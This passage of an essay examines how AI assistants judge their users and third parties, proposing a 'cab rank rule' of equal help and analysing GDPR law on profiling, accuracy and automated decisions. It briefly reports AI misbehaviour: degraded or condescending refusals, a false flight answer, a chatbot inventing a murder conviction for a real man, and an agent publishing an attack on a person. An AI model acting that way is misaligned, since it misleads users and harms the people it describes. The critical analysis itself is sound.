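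Correctly identifying a user as a teenager does not guarantee better treatment. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* compared answers on teenagers' accounts before and after the August launch. Fowler reports that when psychiatrists thought a message called for crisis resources, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of answers before the launch and 23% after. It encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult more often after the launch. Common Sense Media cautions that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests.

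### A cab rank rule for AI

Cargill's proposed remedy is a rule for AI: "Everyone, no matter how unpopular, gets the best help we can ..." It resembles the cab rank rule, which she knows from her training as a barrister, a lawyer who argues cases in court. Barristers must take any case they are competent to handle if they are free and the fee is proper, much as a taxi driver takes the next passenger in the queue. Cargill once represented a sex offender who was entitled to come off the register.

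Under her rule, an assistant may use its judgment of a person to give better advice, but must not let it lower the quality of its work. A court may already dislike a man who shows no remorse, so he needs an especially clear warning about the dentist's letter. She objects to brushing him off with a bad letter. The distinction is sound but hard to apply to a single answer, because a brief reply may be tactful or careless. In her test, the best sign of lower effort is the lack of examples of good excuses, which an unrepentant man needs as much as anyone.

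An assistant can follow this rule and still refuse dangerous requests, because the rule covers who gets help, not what an assistant will help with. Information about the user can still matter. If the man had said he wanted to confront his wife and then asked for her new address, the assistant should have refused, even if it would look up an address for someone else. It would be refusing because of his stated purpose, and it should refuse anyone else who stated the same one. An old conviction found through a web search is a much weaker reason to treat someone differently. It may belong to another person with the same name, and even if it is the user's, giving them poor help with a tax form would protect nobody.

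Age prediction is harder to reconcile with the rule, which, taken strictly, would require the same answer for a 15-year-old and an adult who both ask for violent role-play. An exception for age seems reasonable because the restrictions are meant to protect the user, and OpenAI publishes them and lets users contest the decision. Those conditions would not excuse the false answer about flights to Hawaii or the condescending refusals, which nobody had announced and users could not appeal.

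Answers can also be tailored to the user and still be equally good. One man in the dashboard study kept getting suggestions for dresses and would have welcomed advice based on his actual gender. An assistant could reasonably list cheaper connecting flights first for a traveller on a tight budget, but the traveller's income does not affect whether direct flights exist. A workable version of the rule would let the assistant vary the order, tone and level of detail to suit the user, while keeping the facts and the care taken over them the same.

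A reader of Cargill's post, who mentions having a clinical practice, thought a constant incentive to be nicer and more careful in speech would be good for society. But an incentive works only if people know what it rewards, and users can't see what an assistant has concluded about them. The incentive would also penalise people who are rude because they are frightened or in pain. Cargill also worries that a writing assistant that is always assessing its user's morals would make people less honest about their darker thoughts.

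The rule gives less protection to someone who is not the assistant's user. A barrister owes their best work to the client, not to the other side, and the letting agency's assistant works for the agency. The flat-hunter could reasonably expect the assistant to answer her enquiry as promptly and truthfully as anyone else's, but a duty to give clients the best possible help would not stop it from advising the landlord to turn her down.

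## Profiling under data protection law

Data protection law gives the flat-hunter some rights, even though the assistant works for the agency. In the EU, the GDPR protects everyone whose personal data an organisation handles, whether or not they are a customer. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, including the main chatbot providers.

Personal data means any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable, according to the glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The Commission is Ireland's privacy regulator, and it is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. The data subject is the person the information is about. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. Processing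 means doing almost anything with data, such as collecting, consulting, combining, sharing or deleting it.

The agency's assistant therefore processes personal data when it searches for Anna Berg's name, reads the newspaper report and writes its note to the landlord. Although the report is about another woman, the note concerns the applicant because she may lose the flat.

### Opinions as personal data

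A conviction is information about someone, but it is less clear whether an opinion such as "risky tenant" is too. The leading case on opinions concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who in autumn 2009 failed an open-book exam in finance and management accounting for the fourth time. He asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, which it said contained no personal data. The Irish regulator agreed and declined to investigate. Three courts ruled against Nowak before Ireland's Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

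In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that Nowak's exam answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. The court read "any information" to include information that is "not only objective but also subjective, in the form of opinions and assessments". The information must still relate to the person through its content, purpose or effect. Nowak's answers related to him in all three ways, because they showed what he knew, the examining institute had collected them to evaluate him, and the result could determine whether he entered the profession.

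The note about Berg meets the same tests, since it describes her, is meant to help the landlord choose and may stop her getting the flat. The CJEU was interpreting an older directive, but the GDPR, which replaced it in 2018, defines personal data in nearly the same words.

A person who can access an opinion about them may still be unable to get it changed. The judges held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A wrong exam answer accurately records what the candidate knew that day, so he can't correct it. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* treats this limit on correction as one of the ruling's two key points. The judges' examples of inaccuracy included an institute mixing up two candidates' scripts. That is very close to confusing two people with the same name, so Berg could demand a correction. If the conviction had been hers, the ruling would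 help her much less in challenging the word "risky".

The case also shows that a comment on someone's work can be personal data even if it doesn't judge them as a person. An examiner's comment on an answer relates to the candidate because an exam is meant to establish how that person performed. An assistant that marks named pupils' essays is handling personal data even if it never comments on their character.

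### Does "you are unreliable" count as profiling?

The GDPR defines profiling in Article 4(4). The table applies each part of the definition to an assistant that looks up its user's name and then writes "you are unreliable".

| Part of the definition | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| "Any form of automated processing" | Yes. A program searched, read and wrote. A human may also be involved, because the definition does not require the processing to be solely automated. |
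| "Of personal data" | Yes, if a name, an account or a set of clues makes the user identifiable. |
| Use of the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" | Yes. The answer assesses the user, and it does so from what the assistant found. |
| "In particular to analyse or predict" aspects such as work performance, economic situation, health, interests, reliability or behaviour | Yes. Reliability is on the list, which only gives examples. |

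So the answer is very probably profiling, even if it appears once in a chat window and nobody acts on it. Other answers are less clear. Under European regulators' guidelines on profiling, last revised in 2018, sorting people by known characteristics such as age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, because the purpose has to be an evaluation. By that standard, a list of someone's publications isn't profiling unless it was compiled to evaluate them, for example to show that they are past their best. If an assistant reports that a newspaper called someone unreliable, it may only be passing on a journalist's evaluation, but that would be harder to argue if it had chosen this article over 20 kinder ones.

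A hidden estimate could also count as profiling. ChatGPT's age prediction clearly fits the definition, since it uses account data to predict something about the user. It is less clear whether the estimates of wealth and education that researchers found inside Llama 2 fit, because nobody had built the model to make them.

Nearly all the duties apply to any processing of personal data, whether or not it counts as profiling. Profiling mainly adds an express right to object, a written risk assessment if significant decisions are based on systematic profiling, and, under Article 22, limits on decisions made by software alone.

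### Who is the controller?

When the letting agency uses an assistant to screen enquiries, the agency is the controller, because it decides the purpose, which is choosing tenants, and chooses the tool. The provider is usually a processor, meaning it handles data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. If the provider also uses the conversations for its own purposes, such as training a new model, it becomes a controller for that use.

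The agency can't avoid this role by never looking at the data. In 2018 the CJEU held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about the page's visitors, even though the administrator received only anonymous statistics.

A private user who asks a chatbot about a neighbour also chooses a purpose for the processing. But the provider chooses the model, the search engine and how long to keep a record of the chat, so it will normally be a controller as well. A CJEU ruling makes it harder for a provider to blame the user for the content. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm, the court held in December 2025 that a company hosting advertisements can be a joint controller of the personal data in them if it exerts a decisive influence over the processing for its own purposes. Such a company can't rely on the liability exemptions for neutral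 intermediaries. A chatbot provider has a weaker claim to neutrality than a host, because its own system writes the text.

Suppose instead that the assistant looks up Berg without anyone at the agency or the provider asking it to. The assistant can't be the controller, since only a person or an organisation can be one. The controller is whoever decided that the software would look people up and why, even if they didn't choose each search. If the agency instructed the assistant to find out whatever might help the landlord, the agency set the purpose. If the provider built in name searches that the agency neither wanted nor knew about, the provider is more likely to be responsible, because under Article 28 a processor that sets its own purposes and means counts as a controller.

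The controller is easier to identify when a company runs the assistant on its own platform. Under this test, Meta would be the controller for the prompts that invited Kalie Robins to look into her own family, because no user had asked for them.

### The exemption for personal use

The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Someone who asks an assistant about a blind date before meeting him, and tells nobody, is almost certainly exempt.

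The CJEU has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it denied the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her fellow parishioners on a web page, because anyone on the internet could read them. In 2014 it denied it to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. Under the Lindqvist ruling, a user who publishes an assistant's profile of a neighbour would lose the exemption. Anyone who let an agent publish an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh would probably lose it too. The exemption is also unlikely to cover a person who lets out a single flat, because they are acting for money.

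The GDPR still applies to the provider when the user is exempt. According to its preamble, the law covers controllers and processors that provide the means for personal activities. The date can use the GDPR against the provider, but not against the user who looked him up.

The people who write to a user are in a similar position. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) describes the access that an agent gains through someone's email or direct messages as unprecedented in scale. It points out that the people at the other end probably don't know that an agent may read what they write. Several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, and the regulator secured commitments that they would not. The statement covers only training, so it leaves open whether an agent may read a correspondent's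 message to form a view of them.

### A lawful basis

A controller needs one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. Berg never gave consent, so the agency would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests". That ground applies only if the agency has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the person's interests or rights do not override it.

Checking that a tenant can pay the rent is a legitimate interest. Searching the whole web for anything about her character is much harder to call necessary, since the agency could ask for proof of income. The third question also depends partly on what she could reasonably expect, which resembles the norms in Nissenbaum's contextual integrity. An applicant expects the agency to read her application, but perhaps not her old forum posts.

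A provider can justify running an assistant more easily than an agency can justify investigating an applicant. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave a conversational agent that assists users as an example of a possible legitimate interest. The provider must still show that it needs to process the personal data for that purpose and that the person's interests and rights don't override its own interest.

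### Sensitive and inferred data

Article 9 generally prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

Article 9's prohibition also covers sensitive information inferred from other data. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that publishing the name of someone's partner counts as processing sensitive data, because readers can infer the person's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if the customer may have been buying them for someone else. Article 9 therefore applies to an assistant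 that infers an illness from a person's purchases, even if it describes the illness as only probable.

This is difficult for a general-purpose assistant, which may meet sensitive information in any search result or message. DataAgenda's *NewsBox Datenschutz* (2026), a German privacy newsletter, reports that Article 9 applies even to sensitive details that users type into a chatbot without being asked. A provider can't remove all such details from billions of pages of training text. Stored memory is easier to control, because software can check a note before saving it, although sensitive entries still got into ChatGPT's memories.

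Mentioning a personal fact in public does not by itself allow a company to process other data on the same subject. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned at a public event that he was gay. In 2024 the CJEU held that his remark did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, obtained elsewhere, for personalised advertising.

Article 10 sets a separate rule for criminal convictions. A private company may process data about them only if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Unless Berg's country allows letting agencies to check convictions, the agency shouldn't use the newspaper report, even if it is about the right woman.

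### Telling people about the search

When a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to notify that person. The notice must say who the controller is, what data it has, what it wants the data for and where the data came from. The controller must give notice within one month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to communicate with the person, or the first disclosure if it passes the data to someone else.

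Full compliance with Article 14's notice requirement is close to impossible for a model's training data. The provider would have to write to everyone mentioned on the web pages in it, and most pages give no address. Article 14 exempts notices that would take disproportionate effort, and a provider can plausibly rely on that exemption.

The letting agency has no such excuse, because its assistant has just read the page and is already exchanging messages with the applicant, Berg. It could tell her in a sentence that it found a report of a conviction under her name and will mention it to the landlord. She would then reply that the report is about someone else.

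### Access, correction, erasure and objection

People can also ask for a copy of their data (Article 15), have errors in it corrected (Article 16), have it erased in certain circumstances (Article 17) and object to processing based on legitimate interests (Article 21). After an objection, the controller must stop processing the data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. How well each right works depends on where the assistant keeps the information.

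| Right | Learned in training | Retrieved from the web | Stored in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider can search its training text, but has no list of what the model can produce about a person | A log can show the search terms and pages | The provider can copy out the notes |
| Correction | Further training may change an answer, without any guarantee for other wordings of the question | The assistant can ignore the faulty page, but only the publisher can correct it | The provider or the user can edit the note |
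| Erasure | There is no separate entry to delete | The provider can delete the log and stop using the page for that name | The provider can delete the note |
| Objection | A filter can block answers about a name, including true ones | The provider can block searches for the name | The provider can stop saving notes about the person |

The last two columns describe what is technically possible, but the products don't always achieve it. For example, chatbots sometimes bring up deleted memories. The memory settings are also available only to the user. If a user has complained about someone named Anna for months, Anna can't view the notes about her there. She must write to the provider, which may not be able to tell which Anna the notes refer to.

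BDK Advokati's *Nowak* reports a later Irish appeal ruling that the right of access covers personal data, not the documents containing it. Berg would be entitled to learn what the agency claims about her in its note, but perhaps not to see the whole note.

Chatbots have made it easier to use these rights. The regulator in the German state of Lower Saxony received 4,022 complaints in 2025, about 70% more than the year before. DataAgenda attributes the increase partly to chatbots that draft a complaint for anyone who asks about a privacy breach. The drafts sometimes cite invented case numbers.

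### The wrong date of birth

Noyb, a Vienna-based non-profit that Schrems founded, has tested these rights against a chatbot more directly than any other organisation. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, that he was the public figure.

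noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes a man whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong instead of indicating that it lacked the information. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to send him his data. OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct the data. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those with his name, but that would block all information about him. In response to his access request, OpenAI did not disclose what data it processed, where the data came from or who had received it. Its general position was that factual accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research".

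A wrong birthday does little harm, but it is a useful test because one document can prove the correct date, so the only dispute was whether OpenAI had to fix the error.

The Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply still incomplete. In September the regulator concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 it had reached a complaints unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's log of the case, still listed it as pending in December 2025.

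### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

The second complaint concerns a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen lives in Norway and has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that he had become known through a tragedy in December 2020, when two boys aged 7 and 10 were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim. It said he was their father and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

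None of the crimes took place, but Holmen does have three sons, Trondheim is his home town, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to the real one. He told the BBC that "some think that there is no smoke without fire," and that he was most scared that someone might read the story and believe it.

Some of the true details may not have come from the model. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb acknowledged that Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and that these could have influenced the answer. The other searches had produced different stories, all of them wrong. The possible influence of earlier searches affects what can be concluded about the data OpenAI held on him, but the answer was still false.

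Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb (2025) filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator, alleging a breach of Article 5(1)(d). This article requires personal data to be accurate and controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggested a fine.

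OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint, that it was working to reduce such errors, and that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), web search stopped ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer. But noyb argues that the false information may remain in the model, that hiding it from users is not enough, and that the small notice telling users to check important information doesn't excuse OpenAI from complying with the law.

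That argument is weakest in claiming that the story remains in the model, because it may never have been there. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, by Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, points out that such a statement is new text, not a copy of a mistake in the training data. If so, the model contained tendencies that could produce the story, but no entry that OpenAI could find and delete. Holmen's saved conversation did contain a copy, which OpenAI can delete like any other record. The complaint is stronger about the answer itself, which attached a false conviction to a real man's full name.

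Meyerdierks and Jansen also conclude that a false statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. This distinction seems sensible. If a user asks for a story in which Holmen is a pirate, the reader learns nothing about him. But when Holmen asked who he was, the answer read like an encyclopedia entry, so it appeared factual.

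To keep the case out of Ireland, noyb directed its complaint at OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office had no real power over the model, citing a LinkedIn search that found 22 employees there, most of them in sales and customer service. The attempt failed, and by the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator was in charge of the case. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending.

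### What European regulators have concluded

The European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT in April 2023 and published its report in May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* notes that the Board called its conclusions "preliminary views" because national investigations were still under way. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) quotes the report's finding that warnings help users not to misread the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The task force reasoned that users are likely to take what ChatGPT writes about people as fact. It also rejected technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. OpenAI had given Schrems a similar excuse.

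The Board's opinion of December 2024 addressed a more basic question from the Irish regulator, whether a trained model contains personal data. The Hamburg regulator had argued that summer that it does not, because a language model stores fragments of words and the relations between them, and that people's rights therefore apply only to an assistant's inputs and outputs. The Board took the stricter view that regulators must examine each model, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data or obtaining it through ordinary questions is insignificant.

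If a model fails that test, the GDPR applies to the model file even when nobody is using the model. The difference matters less for Berg or Holmen than it may seem, because even on Hamburg's view, a person's rights apply to the model's outputs, including false answers about them.

### The Italian fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante, took the strongest action against OpenAI. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not told people enough about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of a data breach in March 2023, and ordered a public information campaign.

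The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court's full reasoning, published later, shows that the judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had broken the rules (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the annulment, mistakenly took the ruling to overturn the substance of the decision.

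Jurisdiction is an issue because, under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023. In February 2024 it made its Irish company the provider of ChatGPT in Europe, which ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. The Garante adopted its decision nine months later.

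The judgment therefore gives providers no support on lawful basis or accuracy, but it also gives individuals little to rely on. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023. According to a Cross-Border Data Forum article, an official from another country announced soon after the Italian fine that a decision on OpenAI was ready there too. By the article's count, the Italian fine was the only one issued, and it did not stand.

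### A right to reasonable inferences

If the Irish regulator decided every point in noyb's favour, Holmen would have a remedy, because the conviction attributed to him is factually false. An applicant whom an assistant has called unreliable on the basis of true facts would still have little more than Nowak had, which was the right to see the opinion. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that the GDPR gives people some control over the data that goes into an analysis but much less over what an organisation concludes from it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data.

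Their proposal covers "high-risk" inferences. These are ones that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions, and that an organisation uses for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the controller would have to justify three things:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
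3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference as unreasonable, for instance by adding information that the controller had lacked.

The letting agency would struggle with all three. It would have to explain why it is fair to judge a tenant by a newspaper report, and show that people with fraud convictions miss rent payments more often. It would also need to know how often its name searches find the right person. Current law does not clearly require it to work this out in advance, although the duty of accuracy suggests that it should.

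The proposal has practical weaknesses. Companies would resist disclosing methods they regard as trade secrets, a problem Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss. A language model also has no fixed method for judging tenants, so there may be nothing to test until a deployer defines a fixed task and measures the results. Finally, because statistical reliability is a standard for groups, it would not satisfy someone who, like the diner in Basu's example, objects to a prediction based on people who resemble them.

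### Free expression and access to information

A broader objection is that rules limiting the conclusions one may draw about people restrict speech. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in 2000 that a person's right to control information about themselves amounts to a right to have the government stop others from speaking about them. People often form opinions of each other on little evidence, and no free country makes them first prove that those opinions are statistically reliable. A voter who asks an assistant whether a mayor has kept her promises is asking for an evaluation of a named person, and has a good reason to want it.

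European law protects freedom of expression and information but does not give it priority over data protection. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile the two, with exemptions for journalism, academic work, art and literature. The right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for free expression.

The closest precedent for an assistant that looks people up is the CJEU's 2014 ruling against Google. A Google search for the name of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish citizen, led to two 1998 newspaper notices about a property auction to recover his social security debts. The judges reasoned that searching a person's name lets any user assemble a more or less detailed profile from information that would otherwise have been hard to connect. They held that Google might have to remove such links from searches for his name, even if the newspaper had published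 the notices lawfully and kept them online. His privacy would normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the pages that way, unless he played a role in public life that justified the interference.

An assistant that reads the pages and writes a profile does more than list links, so similar reasoning should apply to it at least as strongly. The remedy is harder to apply. Google could remove one link and leave the rest, but the name filter that OpenAI described to Schrems would have hidden everything about a public figure to suppress one wrong date. Journalists and voters would have lost accurate information along with the error. When an assistant retrieves pages, a remedy closer to Google's is possible, because the provider can exclude one page from searches for one name.

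The objection is much weaker for the letting agency's note. The note has one reader, adds nothing to public debate, and is meant for deciding whether Berg gets a home. The landlord can think what he likes of her, but it could be reasonable to require an agency that sells him tenant screening to show that its reports describe the right person.

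## When a judgment becomes an automated decision

The agency's note about Anna Berg is profiling even if nobody acts on it. If she loses the flat because of it, a stricter part of the GDPR may apply: Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the rule with human dignity, since it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

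### The three conditions

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them about as seriously.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The court reads the word broadly, partly because the law's preamble says a decision may include a "measure". The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

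A decision can be "solely" automated even if a human signs it. Under the European regulators' guidelines on profiling, someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should look at all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

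A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when a company cancels their contract. The guidelines list three factors for identifying effects of similar weight: whether the decision significantly changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. Their examples include losing access to credit, a job or a university place.

### Exceptions and safeguards

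The court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person never objects. Software may make such a decision alone in only three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract between the person and a controller.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

In the first and third situations, the controller must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same protections. The decision may use sensitive data, such as health information, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

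### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

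The regulator in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA itself was making automated decisions. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a third party "draws strongly" on to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The ruling rests on two arguments. First, according to the Wiesbaden court, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score largely determines the outcome. Second, counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules for automated decisions, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

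Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, reads the ruling as extending Article 22 to service providers that generate scores. But the ruling does not turn every score into a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, so the same score could be a decision when one bank receives it and only information when another does. The company that calculates the score may not know which applies.

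### A landlord who always agrees

Suppose the agency's assistant only advises, and the landlord makes every choice himself but has never gone against a note. The agency is then in much the same position as SCHUFA, because it produces an assessment without human involvement and someone else treats it as final. The ruling concerned credit scores, and "risky tenant" is a phrase instead of a probability, but both of the court's arguments apply. Marking the note "for information only" would not help the agency, since SCHUFA had said much the same.

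It is harder to prove that the landlord draws strongly on the notes. Suppose that 200 people applied for 20 flats, the assistant labelled 40 of the applicants risky, and the landlord refused all 40. He had to refuse 180 people whatever he thought of the notes, so the 40 refusals alone are not conclusive. But if the labels made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that all 20 tenants would come from the 160 unlabelled applicants. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the labels affected his decisions.

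For a landlord with 5 flats, 50 applicants and 10 labels, the same chance is 31%, so the pattern is very weak evidence. Even in the larger example, the labelled applicants may have had lower incomes, and the landlord could have noticed this himself and rejected them without relying on the labels. Berg cannot check this from her own refusal alone, because she would need the agency's records.

The effect on her must also be serious enough. In a city where flats are scarce, the agency would have a weak argument that she lost only one flat among many, and a weaker one still if it shows the same note to every landlord it works for.

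If all three conditions hold, the agency needs one of the exceptions. Berg has not consented. A national law might authorise automated tenant screening, but it would have to include safeguards. The agency could also argue that the decision was necessary for the tenancy contract, but an employee could have read her application without searching for her name.

The agency's best way to keep the case outside Article 22 is a real review, in which an employee opens the newspaper report, notices that only the name connects it to the applicant, and is free to delete the note. Such a review would probably also have prevented the mistake.

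### The explanation owed to Berg

People subject to an automated decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused the contract to CK, an Austrian customer, after the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria judged her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

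The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling as a right to an explanation that lets the person understand and challenge the decision. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither would be short and clear enough to use. The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how much different data about them would have changed the result.

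Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company can't withhold information on that ground alone. The company must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

A useful explanation for Berg would be short: the assistant found a report of a fraud conviction under her name, assumed it was about her, and called her risky because of it.

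The agency can't get such an explanation by asking the assistant why it wrote the note, because a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its answer. The agency could better meet the stricter "actually applied" standard by logging the assistant's searches and the pages it read, then running the same application many times with and without the newspaper report. If the assistant writes "risky" only when the report is included, the agency has the kind of comparison the court described.

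### Three harder cases

The conditions give less certain results in other situations where an assistant judges people.

| Situation | Is there a decision? | Is it solely automated? | Is the effect significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter's assistant searches 200 applicants' names and ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 10 applications | Yes, at least for the other 190 | Yes for the 190, probably not for the 10 | Yes, they lose the chance of a job |
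| A support agent decides that a customer is dishonest and closes the account | Yes | Yes, if nobody reviews it first | It depends on the account |
| A chatbot gives one person curter answers | Doubtful | Yes | Almost never |

The recruiter may believe that a human makes the decisions, since she chooses whom to hire, but the ranking decided the outcome for the applicant in 11th place. The recruiter could avoid this by keeping the ranking and reading every application, but then the assistant would save her much less time. Reading a random sample of the 190 lower-ranked applications would help her find errors, but applicants outside the sample would still not get a human decision.

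Closing a bank account or an online seller's shop can cost someone their income, while closing a forum account they rarely use probably isn't significant enough to meet the test. If the account is significant, the company may argue that it had to act to carry out the contract safely. This argument is more convincing for a temporary freeze after a suspicious payment than for permanent closure based on something the agent found under the customer's name. Separately, the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smaller online platforms to have qualified staff supervise the response when users complain about a suspension for breaking the rules.

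A curt reply hardly counts as a decision, and its effect is usually trivial, but false or missing information can matter more. An assistant that falsely tells an applicant there are no free times to view a flat has in effect refused her. The same is true of a benefits chatbot that leaves out the deadline for an appeal. Article 22 could cover both, because a "measure" need not look like a formal decision.

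### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One part amends the AI Act and is already law. The part on the GDPR was still under negotiation in December 2026, so Article 22 had not changed.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22, the right not to be subject to automated decisions, as a list of conditions for making them. The Commission would have kept the three exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection regulators also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

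The Commission's other change would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This could matter more than the wording if companies still need one of the same three grounds.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early member-state compromise that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The second change lasted longer. The preamble to a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), states that a company may automate a decision that a human could also take. It adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

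If that became law, Berg could no longer argue that the automated decision was unnecessary because an employee could have read her application, but she could still argue that checking her income would have been less intrusive than searching for her past.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. The member states and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that. In June, a draft by Parliament's committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

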